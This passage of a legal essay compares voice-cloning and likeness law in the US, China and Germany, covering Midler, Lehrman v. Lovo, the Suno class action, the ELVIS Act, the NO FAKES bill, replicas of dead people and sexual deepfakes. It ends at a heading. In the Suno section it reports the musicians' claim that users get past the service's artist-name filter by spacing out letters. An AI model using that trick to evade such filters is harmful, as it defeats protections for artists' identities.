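In 1985 the advertising agency Young & Rubicam wanted Bette Midler to sing a 1970s hit in a Ford commercial, but her agent refused. The agency then hired Ula Hedwig, who had sung backup for Midler for ten years, and told her to sound as much like Midler's record of the song as possible. It had a licence for the song and did not use Midler's name or picture. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, nevertheless ruled that Midler had a claim. California's statute did not help her, because the court read "voice" there as a person's actual voice, and the voice in the commercial was Hedwig's. But the court held that under the state's judge-made law, it is wrongful to deliberately imitate a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. A jury later awarded Midler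 $400,000.

The audiobook narrator could easily show that the imitation was deliberate, since anyone who feeds her recording into a cloning tool wants her voice or one just like it. It would be harder for her to show that her voice is widely known. *Waits v. Frito-Lay* (1992) made this condition less strict. The singer Tom Waits refused on principle to do commercials, so Frito-Lay and its agency used a man who had spent years perfecting an imitation of him. They wanted the jury to be told that a singer recognised only by his own fans is not widely known. The Ninth Circuit rejected this because fame is a matter of degree and the amount of damages can reflect it. The trial judge had also told the jury that copying Waits's style was not enough, and that people familiar with his voice had to believe he was singing. The Beijing Internet Court had a similar audience in mind in *Yin*.

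In *White v. Samsung* (1992), Vanna White sued over an advertisement for video recorders that used neither her voice nor her face. It showed a robot in a blonde wig, gown and jewellery beside a letter board like the one on the game show *Wheel of Fortune*, where she turned the letters. The Ninth Circuit held that the robot was not her "likeness" under the statute, but let her sue under the judge-made right because the advertisement plainly referred to her and an advertiser can exploit a celebrity's identity in many ways besides using her name or picture. Judge Alex Kozinski warned in dissent that the right had grown too broad. His warning has some force, since much of what identified White was a stage set that belonged to the programme. The Beijing court took a narrower view when it held that Liao's make-up and clothes were not part of her portrait.

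### The "Sky" voice

In September 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the actress Scarlett Johansson to be one of the voices of the company's chatbot, ChatGPT. She declined. OpenAI released five other voices that month, and one of them, Sky, reminded many listeners of the AI assistant Johansson had played in the 2013 film *Her*. In May 2024 Altman asked her agent to reconsider. Two days later, before she had replied, OpenAI demonstrated a new model speaking as Sky, and Altman posted the single word "her". OpenAI withdrew the voice after letters from Johansson's lawyers, and the dispute ended without a judgment. The company denied imitating Johansson and said that Sky was another professional actress using her natural voice. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had hired this actress months before Altman first approached Johansson.

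The advertisers in *Midler* and *Waits* each hired someone to imitate a particular singer. If the Post's account is right, OpenAI chose its actress first, so Johansson would have had trouble proving deliberate imitation. She could have relied on *White* and argued that Altman's post used her identity, regardless of who recorded the voice. But the post's single word was a much weaker reference than the wig, gown and letter board in *White*.

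If Johansson could stop the other actress from licensing her own natural voice, she would gain control over another woman's work because of her fame. At NPR's request, researchers at Arizona State University compared Sky with the voices of about 600 professional actresses and found that Johansson's was more similar to Sky than 98 per cent of the others were. The Chengdu and Shanghai cases lacked a figure of this kind. The resemblance is unusually strong, but about a dozen of those actresses were as close or closer, so it could be a coincidence.

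The older cases also did not settle whether their rule applies when the imitation is itself the product. Ford used a voice to sell cars, whereas OpenAI offered the voice as part of its service. A court might well treat both as commercial uses, but the Ninth Circuit's wording about selling a product fits Ford's use more easily.

### *Lehrman v. Lovo*

Lovo, a company that sells text-to-speech subscriptions, offered cloned voices as its product. Two voice actors in New York, Linnea Sage and Paul Lehrman, recorded scripts for anonymous buyers on the freelance marketplace Fiverr in 2019 and 2020. Sage received $400 for what her buyer called test scripts for radio advertisements. Lehrman received $1,200, and his buyer promised to use the recordings only for internal, academic research. Both buyers worked for Lovo. In 2023 the actors heard a voice on a podcast that sounded identical to Lehrman's.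 They found that Lovo was selling clones of their voices under the names "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman", and that Kyle Snow appeared to be the software's default voice.

They sued, and Lovo asked the court to dismiss every claim. On 10 July, Oetken (2025) decided in *Opinion and Order* which claims could go ahead. A judge at this stage assumes the alleged facts are true, so the ruling settles points of law but doesn't establish what Lovo did.

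| Claim | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity right under New York's sections 50 and 51 | Goes ahead | The sections cover a recognisable clone of a living person's voice |
| Breach of contract | Goes ahead | The buyers agreed in chat messages to limited uses |
| Consumer protection | Goes ahead | Lovo allegedly promised customers full commercial rights it did not have |
| Copyright: playing Sage's recording to investors | Goes ahead | Lovo reproduced part of the recording itself |
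| Copyright: training the model | Dismissed, but the actors may try again | They did not explain how training works |
| Copyright: the cloned voices | Dismissed | Copyright does not cover new sounds that imitate a recording |
| Trade mark: false association | Dismissed | The voices were what the actors sold, not a sign of where it came from |
| Trade mark: false advertising | Dismissed | Lovo openly marketed the voices as clones |
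| Fraud and other general torts | Dismissed | The actors pleaded some inadequately, and federal law displaced others |

According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2025), Lovo's main defence to the publicity claim was that New York had left living people unprotected by recently passing a provision on digital replicas of dead performers. The judge disagreed, because the law had covered living people before the change and a clone represents a person's identity whether she is alive or dead. Another firm, Fredrikson (2025), describes the ruling as an application of the new provision, but the opinion itself places the claims under sections 50 and 51. This is better for most victims, since those sections protect any living person and not only performers. The invented names did not defeat the claim, so a seller in New York probably cannot avoid liability by labelling a clone "AI narration", although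 sellers in France often could.

Judge Oetken rejected Lovo's arguments that the law does not protect voices, or at least not the voices of people who are not celebrities. The trade mark claim still failed, because a trade mark has to tell buyers where something comes from, and the actors' voices were themselves the service that clients paid for. He compared them to photographs of the baseball player Babe Ruth in a calendar, which show what the calendar contains and not who made it. He also imagined a newcomer who naturally sounds like Lehrman. Trade mark liability does not depend on an intent to imitate, so if the claim had succeeded, Lehrman could have sued this newcomer for speaking in their natural voice. The objection is sound, and the Sky actress could have raised it too.

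On copyright, the judge applied a federal provision that limits the rights in a sound recording to the actual sounds it contains, so an independent recording may imitate those sounds, however closely. Skadden's *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning* (2025) stresses that the training claim failed only for lack of detail. The actors might revive it by describing the copying that training involves, although Lovo could then argue that the copying was fair use.

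The contract claims depend on unusually good evidence. Lehrman had asked his buyer to guarantee in writing that nobody would use the scripts for anything else. Most victims have never dealt with the person who cloned them and have no such messages, so the publicity claim is the one that matters to them. Tushnet (2025) observes in *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP* that the ruling leaves the right of publicity as the main basis for suing over a clone.

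### Musicians against Suno

Suno, a company in Massachusetts, runs an AI service that generates songs from written prompts. On 31 August 2026 the songwriter Jason Isbell and three other musicians brought a class action against it in the federal court in Boston, under the publicity laws of 14 states and Puerto Rico. They argue in their *Class Action Complaint* (2026) that Suno built a model in which a musician's name works as a "retrieval key". They say a user who types only the name receives a song, a description and a picture that evoke the musician. The complaint contains no claim that a song copies a recording.

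Their lawyers tested this. Given "buddy guy", the name of a Chicago blues musician, the system produced a song called "Stone Blues in My Shoes", whose vocals, the lawyers say, have his timbre, register and phrasing. Given the name of Ed Calle, a Florida saxophonist and one of the claimants, it produced two Latin jazz songs called "Ed Calle", illustrated with a saxophone and palm trees.

These examples are not equally strong. If listeners who know Buddy Guy would believe that he is singing, his case resembles *Waits*. Calle's complaint does not involve a voice, so he needs a precedent like *White*, and much of what he points to, such as playing Latin jazz in Florida, is true of many musicians. The lawyers answer that the prompt contained only his name, so the output must derive from what Suno's model had learned about him. That may show that the model associates his name with certain music,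 but an encyclopaedia also retrieves facts about a person by name. Calle's better argument is that his name appears as the title of songs in a commercial service, though Suno can reply that the user typed it.

The musicians have also sued under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which requires a company to get consent before it collects identifiers such as voiceprints. Like the data claims in China, this claim concerns what the company did during training and does not depend on whether any listener recognises the result.

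Suno asked the court on 3 November to dismiss the case. Its lawyers compared a name in a prompt to a producer's request for "more of a Jason Isbell vibe" and argued that such descriptions are protected speech (Klein, 2026, *Suno Asks Judge to Dismiss Isbell Likeness Suit, Citing First Amendment*). They also said the service turns names into general tags before generating anything, so "Duran Duran" becomes "New wave, Synth-pop, Pop rock". The musicians call the filter faulty and say users can get past it by typing "t a y l o r s w i f t".

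Suno's other main argument was pre-emption, the rule that federal law displaces state law that conflicts with it. Its lawyers argued that because Congress chose not to protect musical style, the states may not protect it under another name. The Ninth Circuit, whose rulings do not bind a court in Boston, rejected pre-emption in both *Midler* and *Waits* because a voice is more personal than any work that copyright covers. It accepted the defence in *Laws v. Sony Music* (2006), where a record company had lawfully licensed a singer's old recording for use in a new song. Suno generates new sounds, which puts it closer to *Midler*, but its pre-emption argument is stronger when a claim concerns general style more than an identifiable voice.

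On 24 November sixteen more claimants joined, including the band The Chicks and the heirs of the salsa bandleader Willie Colón. Houghton (2026, *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal*) reports that the claimants added musicians from ten more states because Suno had objected that the original four claimants could not sue under the laws of states where they did not live. They also added claims about Suno's newest model, v6. Suno says it trained v6 from scratch on music licensed from Warner and others. The musicians reply that a record company's licence does not include the artist's identity, as the Beijing Internet Court decided about the recordings in *Yin*. They allege that v6 answered the prompt "Willie Colón" with trombone salsa and put his name, with its accent, into the lyrics. If so, some part of the system must have received more than a list of genres.

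Judge Angel Kelley denied Suno's motion the next day "in light of the amended complaint", as The Tokyo Ticker (2026) notes in *Your voice is not a genre*. She did not rule on any of these arguments, although some reports presented the denial as a victory for the musicians. The motion attacked a complaint that the musicians had since replaced, and Suno may make the same arguments against the new one. FindLaw pointed out earlier in the case that no court had decided whether these state laws apply to AI training and generated music, and none has since. The owners of Elvis Presley's and Eminem's music rights have also sued Suno in California, and *Elvis & Eminem v. Suno* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) reports that the Presley suit includes a claim over his voice and likeness.

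### Tennessee's ELVIS Act and other state laws

Tennessee has settled by statute that a cloned voice counts as a voice. The Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act, or ELVIS Act, took effect on 1 July 2024 and amended a 1984 statute that protected names, photographs and likenesses. It gives every individual a property right in her voice. Its definition of a voice covers any sound that people can readily identify and attribute to a particular individual, whether it contains her actual voice or a simulation. Midler could not use California's statute because the voice in the commercial was Hedwig's, which would not have mattered under Tennessee's definition.

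The Act also covers more than advertising. The old statute applied when someone used a person's identity to advertise or to solicit purchases and donations. Now anyone who publishes, performs or otherwise makes available to the public another person's voice or likeness is also liable, if they know that the person did not authorise it. A separate rule covers the makers of cloning tools. The stranger who sells the audiobook would have little defence in Tennessee, because he made the narrator's voice available to the public knowing that she had not agreed. A label on the cover would not change that. She would need to show only that listeners can readily identify the voice as hers.

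Tennessee treats the right as property, so the narrator can sell it, which German and Chinese law do not allow. The Act also lets a record company sue on behalf of an artist under exclusive contract. That may help a singer who cannot afford a lawsuit, but it gives the company a say in a dispute about her identity.

Illinois took a similar approach by amending its Right of Publicity Act, with effect from 1 January 2025. The amendment defines a digital replica as a newly created electronic representation that a reasonable person would connect with a particular individual, in a recording where that individual did not perform. It prohibits knowingly distributing an unauthorised replica to the general public. California and New York have focused on performers' contracts and on people who have died, so a living person who never signed a contract still has to rely mainly on those states' older publicity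 laws.

### The NO FAKES bill

The NO FAKES Act, a bill before Congress, would create a federal right. Senators from both parties introduced it in 2024 and a revised version in April 2025. The revised bill defines a digital replica as a newly created, computer-generated and "highly realistic" representation that people can readily identify as an individual's voice or visual likeness. The definition covers works in which the individual did not perform and performances whose fundamental character someone has materially changed. It excludes ordinary remixing and remastering with the copyright owner's permission.

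The bill would give everyone the right, famous or not, but its definition is narrower than that of California's judge-made right. It would cover an accurate clone of Buddy Guy's singing but not Ed Calle's saxophone, and Vanna White's robot would fall well outside it. The phrase "highly realistic" resembles the test in the Danish draft, but the bill expressly denies publishers a defence based on a disclaimer, so a stranger could not avoid liability by printing "AI narration" on the cover.

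A living person could license the use of her replica but could not transfer the right itself. A licence would be valid only if it is in writing, is signed by her or her representative, describes the intended uses with reasonable specificity and lasts no more than ten years. For a minor, the limit would be five years, a court would have to approve the licence, and it would end when she turned 18. These limits would not apply where a union agreement covers the use. The limits partly address the objection that a property right lets a studio buy a young actor's face for life, although ten years is still a long time at the start of a career.

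The bill would make people liable for publishing an unauthorised replica if they knew it was one or deliberately avoided finding out. Online platforms would have to remove a replica as soon as is technically and practically feasible after a valid notice. Services that host users' uploads would also have to use digital fingerprints, which identify a file by its content, to find further copies. Denmark's draft would give that kind of help to performers but apparently not to everyone else. The US bill excludes news reporting, documentaries, criticism, satire and parody, among other uses, unless the replica is sexually explicit.

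Congress has not enacted the bill. In October 2026 Rijo still described the right of publicity as purely a matter of state law. If the bill does not pass before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

No other federal measure has replaced the state rights. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 concerns intimate images. President Trump's December 2025 executive order directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president cannot repeal a state statute by order. Suno had every reason to look for a federal law that displaces the musicians' claims, and it relied on copyright law, which suggests that no other federal law displaces them. A court may still hold that copyright law displaces particular claims.

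Even the NO FAKES bill would not make the law uniform. It would override state claims over digital replicas in expressive works, except those under state laws on such replicas that existed on 2 January 2025. Tennessee and Illinois would therefore keep their laws. Laws passed later might be overridden, so victims in those states would depend more heavily on the federal right.

### An unknown narrator and a training video

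Suppose a second narrator is hardly known outside her circle of friends and colleagues. A manager at a warehouse company takes ten seconds of audio from her website, clones her voice with an online tool and has it read the script for a video on how to stack pallets. The company shows the video only to its 300 employees. One of them, who used to work with her, recognises the voice and asks her about the job.

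In New York, the narrator's main problem would be that sections 50 and 51 apply only to advertising and trade, and the state's courts have confined them to commercial exploitation. The company does not sell the video or use it to attract customers. She can argue that it used her voice for trade by saving a narrator's fee, but that stretches the meaning of "trade", and she would probably lose. Her obscurity matters less, since Lehrman and Sage were not celebrities either and also relied on what friends and colleagues had heard. *Lovo* would help her much more if the tool's provider had offered her clone to subscribers as a stock voice, because selling the voice is clearly trade.

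Tennessee's definition of a voice helps her because it includes a simulation. But she must still show that the company is liable on one of the Act's grounds. The video does not advertise or solicit anything, and 300 employees on an internal website are probably not "the public". Her claim against the company therefore probably fails in Tennessee too, despite the broad language about a property right. If the company put the same video on YouTube, she would have a good case.

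Under Chinese law the narrator does not need to prove a commercial purpose or publication. Articles 1019 and 1023 of the Civil Code forbid making or using a recognisable voice without consent, and the company has done both. It might invoke Article 1020, which allows some uses of published portraits for classroom teaching, but only as far as necessary, and the company did not need her voice to teach people to stack pallets. Her claim is weakest on recognition, because the test in *Yin* is whether the general public or the public in a relevant field would recognise the voice, and she can point to only one former colleague. The Shanghai courts were more generous to Wang, whose case also began with a question from a single friend, and the narrator can ask the court to consider what the manager uploaded to the tool. She would probably obtain an order to stop and an apology. Compensation would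 be small, since Zhou received only 20,000 yuan in Hangzhou for far more public uses, and a video for 300 warehouse workers is likely to be worth less.

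## Who can consent to a clone, and who decides for the dead?

Cloning a person's voice or face is usually not an infringement if she has agreed to it, however recognisable the clone is. The agreement must come from her or from someone she has authorised. A company that merely owns recordings of her cannot give it, as the court held of the media company in *Yin*. The agreement must also cover the use in question. This requirement causes most of the difficulty, because a clone can be used in ways that neither side had in mind when they signed.

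### Licences, and how they end

China's Civil Code permits licences in Article 993, and two other articles favour the person portrayed. One of them, Article 1021, requires courts to read a disputed clause on the use of a portrait in that person's favour. Permission to use an actress's image "for promotion" would therefore probably cover posters for the drama she acted in, but not a face swap for the sequel.

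Under Article 1022, either side may end the licence at any time on reasonable notice if the contract sets no clear term. If the contract does set one, the person portrayed may end the licence early for just cause, but she must compensate the other side for its loss unless the reason was not attributable to her. These rules were written for portraits, but Article 1023 probably extends them to voices.

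Suppose the audiobook narrator licenses her publisher to clone her voice for five years for "commercial audio", and after two years the publisher starts using the clone in betting advertisements. She can argue under Article 1021 that "commercial audio" meant audiobooks. If the court disagrees, she can still try to end the licence for just cause, and she has a fair argument that she owes the publisher nothing because the publisher changed the use.

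A licence "in perpetuity" is harder to classify. A court could treat perpetuity as an agreed term, in which case she would need just cause to end the licence. But a licence with no end date hardly has a term, and a permanent one comes close to the transfer that Article 992 forbids. A court that resolves doubts in her favour might well let her end it by giving notice.

She would have no such ways out after an outright assignment. In Tennessee, where the right is property, she could sell it to the publisher, and she would then need the publisher's permission before letting anyone else clone her. She could not undo the sale because of the betting advertisements unless the contract allowed it. Buyers have a legitimate reason to want this certainty, because a producer who has built sixty episodes around one face cannot easily replace it. The Chinese rule on fixed terms protects that interest through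 compensation, without binding the performer permanently. Whether she can end the contract matters more than whether it is called a licence or an assignment, because an exclusive, perpetual licence that the buyer may transfer has almost the same effect as an assignment.

### Performers' contracts in California and New York

American states have mostly left the terms of such deals to the parties. California and New York made an exception for performers after the 2023 Hollywood actors' strike. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, feared that studios would demand consent to digital replicas at "initial employment" and reuse the scans without further pay. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Contracts against public policy* (2024), an analysis of bill AB 2602, also quotes the bill's author as saying that some contracts already granted full use of a performer's voice and likeness forever. The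 committee received no opposition to the bill.

AB 2602 became the California Legislature's *Labor Code section 927*. It makes a clause on digital replicas unenforceable, for new performances made from 1 January 2025, if three conditions all hold:

- The replica would do work that the performer would otherwise have done in person.
- The clause lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses.
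- The performer had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights, with the commercial terms set out clearly in a document she signed or initialled, nor a union whose collective agreement expressly covers replicas.

The rest of the contract stands. A missing description doesn't matter if the uses fit the contract and the fundamental character of what the performer recorded, so a studio could presumably still use a clone to repair a garbled line.

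Since a clause fails only if all three conditions hold, a performer who has a lawyer can validly sign a vague clause. A specific clause binds even a performer without a lawyer, including one that gives away the use of her face for fifty years in return for a hundred dollars. The section ensures that somebody understood the deal, but it sets no minimum price or maximum term. It can still void the broad boilerplate that used to be common. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) reports that the bill's author gave an example of a clause that would fail, in which a "Player" consents to the use of name, "voice (actual or simulated)" and more.

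The New York State Senate's *Contracts for the creation and use of digital replicas* (2025) sets out a rule similar to California's. New York's rule covers only contracts made or changed on or after 1 January 2025, whereas California's also covers older contracts if the new performance comes after that date. New York's is also limited to replicas that a layperson could not readily tell from the real voice or likeness. Its text is clumsier too. On one reading, a clause is valid even if the performer had no lawyer and the contract does not specifically describe the uses, as long as the licensing terms are clear and the performer signed them separately. That would remove much of the protection.

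Both statutes apply to contracts for personal or professional services. They might therefore not protect someone who only sells photographs to a catalogue of faces and was never going to act. The NO FAKES bill would go further by capping the length of a licence.

### Faces for rent

Such catalogues exist in China, where microdrama producers need faces. The Next Web's *The AI that took their jobs is now renting their faces*, citing the news site Rest of World, reports that platforms pay people between US$15 and US$700 to license their faces for AI dramas and advertisements. Producers search by age, gender and type, such as "girl-next-door". About 300 users of ActID, a Shenzhen platform, had agreed to license their image, but productions had licensed only around ten of those faces, at 99 to 500 yuan an episode.

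Direct deals can be worse. *As AI Takes Over Micro-Dramas, Will Actors Have to Sell Their Likenesses* (Tang, 2026) describes Dai Zongqi, a 33-year-old actress with credits, who had not booked a job in weeks when a casting director offered her 500 yuan for a year's use of her face. In bulk deals, 10,000 yuan buys perpetual rights to 50 faces for one drama, or 200 yuan a face. Joey Wang, the star of the 1987 film *A Chinese Ghost Story*, licensed her younger likeness to a games company for three years, reportedly for a seven-figure sum. Per year, that would be more than 600 times what Dai was offered. Wang's contract also limited how the company may use her likeness and the age at which it may show her.

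There is also a market for famous voices. The actors Michael Caine and Matthew McConaughey made deals in 2025 with the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs, according to an Associated Press report carried by KSL. McConaughey uses his clone for a Spanish audio version of his newsletter, and companies can apply to license Caine's voice through a marketplace. Both men have advisers and can afford to turn down a deal, so their consent is about as free and informed as consent to a clone can be.

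The argument for letting Dai sell as well is that it is her face. Actors have always earned money from their looks. A law that stopped her from licensing hers would take away an option without giving her a role, and producers could keep using invented or stolen faces and pay her nothing. A casting agent in Shanghai advises unknown actors to "Sell first, earn first". Some platforms also ask for consent fairly carefully. Sixth Tone's *Chinese Users Find Little Money in ‘Selling’ Their Faces to AI* (2026) reports that users can specify which scenes they allow, such as villains, deaths or romance, and that buyers can request a single use or project, which the user must accept within 24 hours.

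But sellers often cannot know what they are agreeing to. The lawyer Li Yunkai, quoted in *Rent your face for AI dramas?* (Li, 2026), warns that one authorisation may allow a company to use a face in several productions, train models on it or sub-license it to strangers. Withdrawing consent later does not remove the face from a trained model. When Dai asked to go through the terms of her offer, the director was not interested. Xu Fang, a model in Shanghai who is suing a fashion brand over his face, refuses to sell at any price because a buyer might portray him in a degrading way. The researcher Joanne Kuai adds in the Lowy Institute's *Losing face?* that a single modest fee can pay for endless reuse, while the firms that own the videos keep the proceeds. She suggests that continued commercial use might need fresh consent or further payment.

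These objections are strong, but they apply more to open-ended terms than to payment. A licence limited to one drama and named kinds of scenes, with no AI training or sub-licensing, leaves few future uses for the seller to foresee, and would be fair even at a low price. The bulk deals that grant perpetual rights do need a legal remedy. Articles 1021 and 1022 provide part of one, but a seller who earned 200 yuan is unlikely to hire a lawyer to use them.

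Individual consent also does not protect other people from the effects of a sale. Dai compares the trade to "a vegetable market without price controls", since each actor who sells cheaply lowers the price for the others and may take live roles away from them. One platform, New Claw, sets a minimum price of 500 yuan per image for this reason. The minimum may not help much. Many people who registered their faces months ago have earned almost nothing, because producers mainly want celebrities and can generate an unknown face for free.

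### Opting in and opting out

A licence is a form of opting in, because nobody may use a person's voice or face until she agrees. Under an opt-out rule, others may use it until she objects. OpenAI used both approaches when it launched Sora 2, a video generator with its own social app, on 30 September 2025. Living people had to opt in. The app was supposed to show a real person only if she had recorded herself for a feature called "cameo", and she could decide who might use the cameo and withdraw it later. For copyrighted characters, OpenAI started with an opt-out rule, which left studios to object if they didn't want their characters used. The studios protested, and within days Sam Altman promised them controls closer to the opt-in model.

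Under an opt-out rule, a person who doesn't want to be cloned has to discover that the app exists, find the form and perhaps do the same for every competing app. An opt-in rule protects even people who have never heard of the app, but only if its filters work. Videos with the voice and likeness of the actor Bryan Cranston appeared on Sora although he had never agreed. On 20 October OpenAI expressed regret in a joint statement with him and SAG-AFTRA and said it had strengthened its safeguards.

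Chinese law requires people to opt in to recognisable clones of themselves, so a provider could not defend itself by saying that they had not filled in an objection form. For training on personal information that is already public, the 2026 Opinion is closer to an opt-out rule.

The dead cannot record a cameo, but OpenAI let Sora users depict "historical figures" without one. People soon made videos of Martin Luther King Jr., some of them degrading, and his daughter Bernice King publicly asked people to stop. On 16 October 2025, OpenAI and King's estate announced that Sora would no longer generate his likeness while the company improved its safeguards. OpenAI acknowledged a free-speech interest in depicting historical figures, but said families should ultimately have control and other estates could ask for the same treatment.

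In effect, OpenAI applied an opt-out rule to the dead and left their families to invoke it. King's estate is a well-organised company that has licensed his words and image for decades. It also had a favourable precedent from Georgia, King's home state, where the state's Supreme Court held in a 1982 case about plastic busts of him that the right of publicity survives death and passes to heirs. No court decided whether that right covers a video that a user makes with an app. Most families have neither an estate company nor a favourable precedent, and they may never learn that a video exists.

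### China: a claim for relatives

Under Article 994 of China's Civil Code, a dead person's spouse, children and parents may sue if somebody harms the dead person's name, portrait, reputation, honour, privacy, remains "or the like". Other close relatives, meaning siblings, grandparents and grandchildren, may sue only if there is no spouse or child and the parents are dead. The article sets no time limit, but protection ends when the last of these relatives dies.

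Under the 2026 Opinion, courts are to support relatives' claims under Article 994 if someone makes or uses a virtual digital figure of a dead person without authorisation and this harms the person's name, portrait, reputation or similar interests. The rule does not mention synthetic voices, although the Opinion treats voices separately when it deals with the living. Relatives who object to a cloned voice alone would have to rely on "or the like" in the Code. They should succeed, since a court has little reason to protect a dead person's portrait but not their voice.

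In China, commercial use of a dead person's name can count as harm even if it does not insult them. CCPIT Patent & Trademark Law Office's *Beyond 'Hepburn Time'* (2026) describes a non-AI case about a restaurant called "Angel's Hepburn Time". From 2014 the restaurant used the name and pictures of Audrey Hepburn, who had died in 1993, on its storefront, website and social media. Her son Luca Dotti sued. The restaurant argued that her rights had lapsed, that he had no standing, and that it had not tarnished her. The court held that the Chinese public firmly associated the name with the actress and that using it commercially misled consumers into assuming a connection. It ordered the restaurant to stop using her name, apologise and pay 200,000 yuan.

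The restaurant's use of Hepburn's name was, if anything, flattering, so the award protects the name's commercial value. This makes Chinese law similar to the *Marlene Dietrich* judgment, but the two differ when the heirs are not relatives. If an actress leaves everything to a charity, the charity could claim for commercial uses in Germany, while in China the claim would still belong to her relatives.

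### Germany: dignity without end, money for ten years

The German courts first developed protection for the dead in a dispute over a novel. Klaus Mann's *Mephisto*, published in exile in 1936, follows an actor who makes his career under the Nazis. Readers recognised the character as Gustaf Gründgens, and after Gründgens died in 1963 his adopted son sued to stop a West German edition. The Federal Court of Justice upheld a ban in 1968, and in 1971 the Federal Constitutional Court let the ban stand on an evenly split vote. The constitutional court held that only the living have a right to develop their personality freely. The court also held that the state's duty to protect human dignity continues after death, although the need for protection fades as people forget the dead person.

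*Mephisto* would help relatives against a replica that has Gründgens praising Hitler, but much less against one that reads bedtime stories, because that hardly distorts who he was. The financial component recognised in *Marlene Dietrich* covers the second replica if someone makes money from it. In 2006, in a case about the actor Klaus Kinski, the Federal Court limited that component to ten years after death. It took the period from the portrait statute of 1907, which requires the relatives' consent to publish a person's picture during the ten years after death.

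### California and New York: property with an expiry date

California treats a dead celebrity's publicity right as property, which she could leave by will or sell before her death. The right expires 70 years after death, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of AB 1836. The older law covered merchandise and advertising but excluded films, books, songs and other expressive works, so a studio could have put a dead actor in a new film without asking anyone. The California Legislature's *AB-1836 Use of likeness* (2024) changed this for digital replicas. Anyone who produces or distributes one in an audiovisual work or sound recording without the right holders' consent now owes them $10,000 or their actual damages, whichever is greater. Satire, documentaries and some other uses still don't require consent.

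New York has protected dead personalities since 2021, for 40 years after death. According to Skadden's *Two Newly Enacted New York Laws Will Regulate Certain AI-Generated Images* (2026), the person must have lived in New York when she died, and her name, voice or likeness must have had commercial value then or gained it because of her death. At first, heirs could object to a replica of a performer only if it was likely to deceive the public into thinking they had authorised it, and a conspicuous disclaimer was enough to rule that out. Legislators have since removed the deception requirement, according to Right of Publicity Roadmap's *New York*. An amendment that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 requires producers to get the heirs' consent before using a replica in an audiovisual work, a sound recording or a live musical performance, according to Katten's *Fashion and entertainment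 professionals take note*.

| Law | Who may sue | For how long | For which injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, Article 994 | Spouse, children and parents, then other close relatives | While any of them is alive | Harm to name, portrait, reputation and the like, including commercial use |
| Germany, dignity | Close relatives | No fixed term, but weaker as memory fades | Serious distortion of the dead person's image |
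| Germany, pictures | Spouse or partner and children, then parents | 10 years | Publication without their consent |
| Germany, financial component | Heirs | 10 years | Unauthorised commercial use |
| California | Heirs or buyers of the right | 70 years | Use on goods or in advertising; replicas in films and recordings |
| New York | Heirs or buyers of the right | 40 years | Commercial use; replicas in films, recordings and live music |

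### A dead schoolteacher

The laws that protect people for longest after death do not protect the most people. Suppose a company uses videos from a school's website to build a talking replica of a teacher who died last year, and offers it to her former pupils for a monthly fee without asking her family. The replica is accurate and kind. Her family probably has no claim under the California and New York statutes, because her voice and face had no commercial value when she died. Her relatives could sue in China, where Article 994 protects everyone. In Germany they could object to the moving picture for ten years after her death. If the replica only spoke, they would have to argue that the company is exploiting a financial value she never had, or that a kind and accurate imitation distorts her.

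The Chinese rule is the best of these for ordinary families, but it does not settle disputes between relatives. If the teacher's husband commissions the replica and her mother objects, both have standing under Article 994, and neither the Code nor the Opinion specifies whose authorisation counts. The *Marlene Dietrich* judgment at least binds German heirs to the dead person's own wishes.

The Chinese Code already has a better rule for a comparable decision, organ donation. Under Article 1006, the spouse, adult children and parents may donate a dead person's organs only if they decide jointly and in writing, and only if the person did not refuse while alive. A court could apply the same rule to replicas. The mother could then veto the replica, and the teacher could have ruled it out herself. Consent given before death should also be respected. Before he died, the actor You Benchang authorised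 an AI drama to use his likeness and voice. A relative who dislikes the result should not be able to revoke that permission unless the producer exceeds it.

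## How does the law protect people from sexual deepfakes?

A sexual deepfake shows a real person naked or in a sexual situation that never happened. Suppose a hospital porter makes a deepfake of a nurse he works with, prints "AI-generated" across it and sends it to three colleagues. The nurse is not famous, the porter earns nothing, and none of the colleagues thinks the picture is real. A right of publicity would probably not help her, because in most American states she would have to show he used her likeness for commercial advantage. The Danish draft might not help her either, since the label prevents confusion. But she still has to work with three people who have seen the picture. A right based on dignity covers this injury, because a picture can degrade someone even if nobody sells it or is deceived by it.

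Commercial rights apply to some sexual deepfakes. If a website charges subscribers to see an actress's face in pornography, she may well have a publicity claim. But if a court awarded her the usual licence fee, it would be treating the wrong as a failure to pay for something she would never have sold.

### *Cheng v. Sun*

Cheng and Sun belonged to the same WeChat photography group. Sun used AI to turn Cheng's profile picture, in which she was fully dressed, into an anime-style image of a scantily clad woman. He posted it in the group, where it drew vulgar comments about her. She repeatedly asked him to stop, but he made more images and sent them to her privately. They showed a figure with a bare chest, wooden legs and three arms. China IP Law Update's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence* translates the Beijing Internet Court's account of the case.

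The court found that the group post infringed Cheng's portrait right, because members of the group could tell whom the image showed, and her right to reputation, because it lowered their opinion of her. It found that the images in the private messages infringed her general personality right, because they humiliated her and violated her dignity. The court ordered Sun to apologise publicly and to compensate her for emotional distress. Neither side appealed.

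*Beijing Internet Court Published Model AI-related Cases* (Davidson and Ng, 2026) summarises only the findings on portrait and reputation, so English readers can miss the finding on the private messages. The messages are the harder part of the case. Only Cheng received them, so they could hardly have changed what other people thought of her. The portrait right also fitted them poorly, because the Civil Code defines a portrait by whether others can recognise the person, so the general right was used to cover them.

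This result comes close to Ruan's threshold for dignity, which requires only that the claimant recognise herself, but the court reached it without changing the definition of a portrait. It was also clear that Sun meant Cheng, because he had made the images from her photograph and sent them to her.

Most of the newer laws on sexual deepfakes cover only realistic fakes. Such a law would have left Cheng without a claim over any of the images, because nobody could have mistaken a three-armed cartoon for a photograph.

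### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

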